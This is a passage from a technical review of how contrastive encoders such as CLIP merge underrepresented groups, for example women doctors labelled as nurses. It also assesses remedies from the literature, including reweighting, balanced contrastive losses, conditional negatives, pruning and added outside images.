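The clearest evidence of wrong decisions about people comes from an image encoder. In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) tested a version of CLIP on 25,416 photographs of people in 42 occupations. It labelled 78.2% of women doctors and 39.4% of men doctors as nurses, and labelled only 13.4% of the women and 37.2% of the men correctly. The system chose the occupation whose text description best matched the image. It didn't use a classifier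 trained on labelled photographs, so a shortage of labels at that stage can't explain the mistakes.

Yasser and colleagues also intervened inside CLIP's image encoder, which has 384 attention heads, small components that each contribute to the final representation. They picked four that seemed to carry information about gender and replaced each one's output with its average over all the photographs. The share of women doctors labelled as nurses fell from 78.2% to 55.3%, and the share labelled correctly rose to 29.6%. The results for men hardly changed. Removing four random heads from the same layers had almost no effect on the overall measure of gender bias.

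This test is more targeted than the CIFAR-10 mediation analysis because it changes a particular part of the encoder instead of replacing the whole network. It shows that information about gender caused some of the mistakes. But accuracy on nurses fell by 5.4 points, so removing the heads partly moved the errors to another occupation. Yasser and colleagues also chose the heads using the same bias measure as in the final evaluation, which may exaggerate the benefit. They don't examine how many images of women doctors were in CLIP's training data, so the mistakes could come from a scarcity of those images or from a strong association between women and nursing.

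Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) connect an encoder's bias to its training data in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*. LAION-400M is a public collection of about 400 million captioned images. They labelled the apparent gender of nearly 200 million people in the images. For each of more than 2,000 words for roles and occupations, they calculated how often the accompanying images showed women instead of men. They then measured whether CLIP placed the word closer to images of women or of men. In a linear fit, the gender balance in the training images predicted 57% to 71% of the variation in CLIP's gender associations, depending on the test images.

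This is strong evidence that the gender balance in captioned images shapes CLIP's associations, but it doesn't test scarcity itself. The audit treats a word with 1,000 images the same as a word with a million if the share of women is equal. Girrbach and colleagues also excluded words with fewer than 100 occurrences, and their results for race were inconclusive because too few captions linked the words to people who weren't white. The audit therefore has the least data about the groups most likely to merge with larger ones.

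## What reduces the merging

Balanced training data would remove the cause of the merging, but researchers often can't collect enough examples of a scarce group. The alternative is to change the training. Each change also tests an explanation of merging, since a change that addresses the real cause should restore the distances between groups that balanced data would give. Few researchers have checked whether this happens, because most measure only accuracy.

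| Remedy | Group labels needed | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Give scarce groups more weight | Yes | Accuracy |
| Alter hard-to-learn images more strongly | No | Distances between pairs of classes, accuracy |
| Balance a loss that already uses labels | Yes | Angles between classes, accuracy |
| Choose training pairs by gender | Gender, sometimes class too | Accuracy, gaps between groups in decisions |
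| Switch off small neurons during training | No | Accuracy |
| Add similar images from elsewhere | No | Accuracy, overall separation of clusters |

### Giving scarce groups more weight

In the block model of Maity and colleagues, a group's share πⱼ affects the loss in three ways. It determines how often the group's members serve as anchors, as partners and as negatives. Suppose a developer multiplies every member of group j by 1/(Kπⱼ) in all three roles, where K is the number of groups. Every share then becomes 1/K, so the shares cancel out of the attraction weight, which becomes

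wₖⱼ = αₖⱼ / Σₘ αₖₘ

This is the weight that balanced data would give. In the earlier example with a connectivity of 0.4, group 1 had 100 members and the other two groups had 3,150 each. Each member of group 1 now counts 21.3 times, and each member of the other groups counts 0.68 times. The 90 links within group 1 count as 1,920, and the 1,260 links to group 2 count as 853, the same as with equal groups. Group 1's attraction toward group 2 falls from 93% to 31%, and the best cosine between them falls from 0.91 to 0.58.

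Whether reweighting reduces merging depends on where the weights are applied. The simplest kind multiplies only each anchor's loss, which leaves the attraction weights unchanged. In the same example, solving the objective with these weights gives a cosine of 1, so the groups merge completely. Group 1's own loss pulls it toward group 2, while the losses of group 2's members mostly push it away, so weighting the anchors strengthens the pull relative to the push.

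Maity and colleagues recommend reweighting, but they don't test it or say which terms to weight. Reweighting requires group labels, which unlabelled datasets lack, and it can't give 50 photographs of automobiles the variety of 5,000 different ones.

### Boosted contrastive learning

*Contrastive Learning with Boosted Memorization* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2022) proposes boosted contrastive learning, which needs no labels. Networks tend to learn common patterns first and memorise unusual ones later, so a loss that stays high suggests that an image is rare. The method tracks a running average of each image's loss and applies stronger alterations to images with a high average.

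Maity and colleagues tested this remedy on CIFAR-10 with three repetitions. Theirs is the most direct test of a remedy because they measured the same distance ratios as before.

| Scarce class | Ratio to its closest class, SimCLR | Ratio, boosted | Accuracy lost, SimCLR | Accuracy lost, boosted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile | 0.78 | 0.829 | 9.5 points | 5.3 points |
| Truck | 0.832 | 0.897 | 7.9 points | 3.7 points |

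Boosting undid only 22% of the fall in distance for automobiles and 39% for trucks, but it recovered 44% and 53% of the lost accuracy. If the average distance were the only problem, distance and accuracy would probably have recovered by more similar amounts. Boosting may also have repaired something that the distance ratio doesn't capture, such as weakly learned features.

The block model doesn't clearly predict that boosting helps, because stronger alterations don't change a group's share and can create links between classes as well as within them. A more natural explanation is that stronger alterations make rare images harder to match with their partners, so these images have more influence on what the encoder learns. In the block model, giving rare automobiles more influence increases merging, because many of their partners are trucks. But in SimCLR, an automobile's only partner is its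 own altered copy, so more influence should help the encoder learn what sets automobiles apart.

However, a high loss doesn't reliably show that an example comes from a rare class. A badly lit photograph of a truck may also be hard to learn, and the method would then boost an example from a common class.

### Balancing a loss that uses labels

Balanced contrastive learning is a different method, although research papers abbreviate both as BCL. It modifies the supervised contrastive loss, in which all examples of a class are one another's partners. Let vᵢ be the representation of example i, which belongs to class y. Its loss under balanced contrastive learning is

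ℓᵢ = −(average of vᵢ·vⱼ/τ over the other examples j in class y) + log Σₖ (average of exp(vᵢ·vₘ/τ) over the examples m in class k)

The standard supervised contrastive loss sums the exponentials over all examples in its second term, so large classes contribute most of the repulsion. Averaging within each class before summing gives every class equal weight.

Jeong, Sohn and Lee (2026), in *Rethinking Representation Geometry in Supervised Contrastive Learning under Long-Tailed Data*, prove that this isn't enough. The total loss still averages over examples. If class y has n_y of the n examples and L_y is their average loss, then

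total loss = Σ_y (n_y/n) L_y

so a large class still counts more as a source of anchors. Suppose all the classes are equally far apart. Bringing classes y and k slightly closer then raises the total loss at a rate proportional to n_y + n_k. Each class therefore gets a stronger push from large classes than from small ones, and the equal arrangement can't be the best one. Earlier work had concluded that it was, but Jeong and colleagues trace this to a lower bound that the loss cannot reach.

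They correct the problem by averaging over classes instead:

total loss = (1/K) Σ_y L_y

With this "fully balanced" loss, the best arrangement places each class at a single point, with a cosine of −1/(K − 1) between any two of these points. This requires at least K − 1 dimensions and a batch that contains every class.

Minimising the three losses for one large class and two small ones shows how much the last step matters. The values below are for a temperature of 1 and very large batches, and they don't come from trained encoders.

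| Loss | Cosine between small classes, shares 50%, 25%, 25% | Cosine between small classes, shares 90%, 5%, 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised contrastive | −0.27 | 0.81 |
| Balanced | −0.31 | 1.00 |
| Fully balanced | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Balancing the negatives helps a little when the imbalance is mild, but makes the small classes merge completely when it is severe. The large class then supplies 90% of the anchors, and balancing makes each of them push the small classes away much harder, so the small classes end up together at the point opposite the large class.

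In trained networks, the improvement is modest. On ImageNet-LT, which has 1,000 classes of 5 to 1,280 photographs each, accuracy rose from 56.0% with balanced contrastive learning to 56.6% with the full correction. For classes with fewer than 20 photographs, it rose from 36.2% to 37.5%. Jeong and colleagues also measured the average cosine between class centres, which fell from 0.331 to 0.230 for the rare classes of an imbalanced version of CIFAR-100, still far from the ideal of about −0.01.

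One reason for the shortfall is the batch size. The correction weights the classes in each batch equally, but a class with five photographs appears in only about 1% of batches of 256. Over all of training, the most common class still gets about 86 times as much weight as the rarest. Ordinary reweighting would make up for this. The two methods are identical when the whole dataset is in one batch. But on CIFAR-100, ordinary reweighting slightly lowered accuracy, from 51.65% to 51.45%, while the batch-based correction raised it to 52.14%.

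Two other studies changed the angles between classes more directly. *Engineering the Neural Collapse Geometry of Supervised-Contrastive Loss* (Gill, Vakilian and Thrampoulidis, 2023) added fixed vectors called prototypes to every batch, with one position for each class. With 100 copies of each prototype, the CIFAR-10 classes ended up at nearly equal angles to one another, even when half of the classes had a hundredth of the usual number of photographs. Without prototypes, the angles between small classes shrank as the imbalance grew, under both the supervised contrastive loss and a version of balanced contrastive learning.

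In *Symmetric Neural-Collapse Representations with Supervised Contrastive Loss*, Kini, Vakilian and colleagues (2023) got a similar result by replacing every negative coordinate in the encoder's output with zero. Two vectors without negative coordinates can't be more than 90 degrees apart, so small classes can no longer gather at a point opposite a large one. The class means ended up at right angles to each other whatever the imbalance. On CIFAR-100 with a hundredfold imbalance between common and rare classes, accuracy rose only from 43.5% to 43.8%.

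These results support the explanation of minority collapse, because limiting or balancing the repulsion removes the collapse. They are weaker evidence about automobiles and trucks in unlabelled training, where resemblance also draws classes together. An average over all classes could also improve while one similar pair stays close.

Equal angles between classes aren't always desirable either. They put automobiles as far from trucks as from frogs, which discards a real similarity. If the labels are occupations, the ideal arrangement gives all surgeons the same vector, so women and men surgeons merge completely.

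### Changing which examples count as similar

Maity and colleagues also suggest weakening the links between a scarce group and its neighbour, which they call "surgery" on connectivity. In the three-group example, reducing the connectivity from 0.4 to 0.1 while group 1 is scarce lowers the cosine from 0.91 to 0.56, close to the 0.58 of balanced data. Cutting all the links lowers it to −0.05, which separates the groups much more than balanced data would. The right amount therefore depends on connectivities that nobody has measured.

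The method they cite as a model for changing the links changes only the negatives. In *Conditional Contrastive Learning for Improving Fairness in Self-Supervised Learning* (Ma, Tsai and colleagues, 2021), all the negatives for an example share its value of a sensitive attribute, such as gender. *An Attention-based Framework for Fair Contrastive Learning* (2024) describes the positive pair in this method as two altered copies of one example, as in SimCLR.

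*Conditional Contrastive Learning with Kernel* (2022) explains why using negatives of the same gender should work. If every negative for a woman surgeon's biography is also about a woman, gender can't help the encoder pick out the biography's partner, so training doesn't reward the encoder for keeping information about gender.

Which groups merge depends on the attribute used for conditioning. Conditioning on gender encourages the encoder to place women surgeons with men surgeons. Conditioning on occupation would encourage it to separate them, because every negative would be another surgeon, so gender would help distinguish examples but profession would not.

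Positive pairs can steer the encoder more strongly, because they penalise it for encoding a difference rather than just removing the benefit of doing so. *DualFair* (2023) pairs each record with a generated version that has a different sensitive attribute, and takes the negatives from people with the same attribute. For biographies, the nearest equivalent would be to pair each text with a copy whose pronouns are swapped. *FairContrast* (2025) also uses class labels, and pulls together people of the same class but different sensitive groups.

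The earlier example based on Shen and colleagues' model shows the effect of such pairs. Women surgeons were slightly closer to women dentists than to men surgeons, with a gender distance ratio of 0.94. If extra pairs of women and men surgeons raise the connectivity between them from 0.40 to 0.50, the ratio rises to 1.18, and women surgeons become closer to men surgeons than to women dentists. If the extra pairs instead match women surgeons with women dentists and raise their connectivity from 0.43 to 0.50, the ratio falls to 0.80.

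Each choice of which biographies to pair teaches the encoder to discard the information that differs between them. A biography with swapped pronouns differs from the original only in its gendered words, so the encoder can still learn about the surgeon's speciality. Pairing two different surgeons teaches it to ignore their specialities too. Pairing a surgeon with a dentist of the same gender teaches it to ignore the profession, which would ruin a job search.

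The published results measure decisions but don't measure whether groups merge. On UCI Adult, a dataset of census records, Ma and colleagues report that conditional negatives cut the gap between groups in favourable predictions from 0.23 to 0.06. Performance rose from 0.62 to 0.69 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, so removing a sensitive attribute needn't make predictions worse. Choosing pairs by gender also doesn't help when a classifier mistakes paralegals of both genders for attorneys.

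### Switching off small neurons

Liao and colleagues aim to strengthen the learning of rare features, which encoders learn weakly. At each training step, their method temporarily switches off the neurons with the smallest weights, calculates the loss with the remaining neurons, and updates the whole network. This is called pruning, although every neuron stays in the finished encoder. The method adapts earlier ones and needs no labels.

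Pruning should help because neurons that respond to rare features tend to have small weights. When pruning turns these neurons off, examples with those features become harder to match, so their loss rises and they influence the update more. In the simplified model, the guaranteed strength of a rare feature no longer depends on how rare it is. In the earlier example with 100 features, the guarantee on neurons specialised for the rare feature also recovers from one in 100 million to about one in 100. The proof assumes that the pruned neurons are exactly those aligned with the rare feature, which a developer can't ensure.

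Pruning clearly raised accuracy on photographs. Liao and colleagues trained encoders on imbalanced data, then trained a linear classifier on the encoders' representations. The gap in this table is the difference in accuracy between the most common fifth of classes and the rarest fifth.

| Dataset and imbalance | Accuracy without pruning | Accuracy with pruning | Gap without pruning | Gap with pruning |
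|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 100 to 1 | 74.2% | 81.3% | 5.7 points | 5.6 points |
| CIFAR-100, 100 to 1 | 47.1% | 54.9% | 7.1 points | 4.4 points |
| ImageNet, 256 to 1 | 63.2% | 65.1% | 8.5 points | 7.2 points |

The CIFAR-100 result fits the theory, since rare classes gained the most. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose by seven points but the gap between common and rare classes barely changed, so both must have gained about the same amount. Pruning may therefore improve encoders in general as well as strengthen rare features. If weak features cause merging, pruning should also move underrepresented automobiles away from trucks, but these experiments didn't measure distances between classes.

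### Adding outside images

Hoang, Lee and Kang (2025), in *Unsupervised Contrastive Learning Using Out-Of-Distribution Data for Long-Tailed Dataset*, supplement scarce classes with unlabelled images from other sources. They first cluster the training images by their representations and treat a cluster as probably scarce if its images have few close neighbours. They then select 10,000 images from a collection of 300,000 varied images, mostly ones near the scarce clusters, and add them to the training data.

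The encoder trains on the combined data, with each image's three nearest neighbours as additional partners and another loss that keeps the outside images apart from the original ones. A final stage trains on the original images alone, using the first encoder to choose partners and negatives.

On an imbalanced CIFAR-10, this raised SimCLR's accuracy from 75.3% to 90.3% overall, and from 70.2% to 87.4% for the rarest classes. A version with the outside images but without the neighbour pairs and the final stage reached 84.7%, so the outside images weren't responsible for the whole gain.

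In the block model, outside images that resemble automobiles would raise the automobile group's effective share, even if none of them shows an automobile. But images that resemble both automobiles and trucks could strengthen the connection between the two groups. Hoang and colleagues report that their clusters score better on compactness and separation than those of an earlier method that also used outside images. The scores cover all clusters together, so they don't show whether any particular pair moved apart.

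The method could also fail where merging is worst. If scarce automobiles already lie among trucks, they have plenty of close neighbours, so their cluster won't look scarce and will attract few outside images. Some of their nearest neighbours will be trucks, so training will treat automobiles and trucks as partners and pull them closer.
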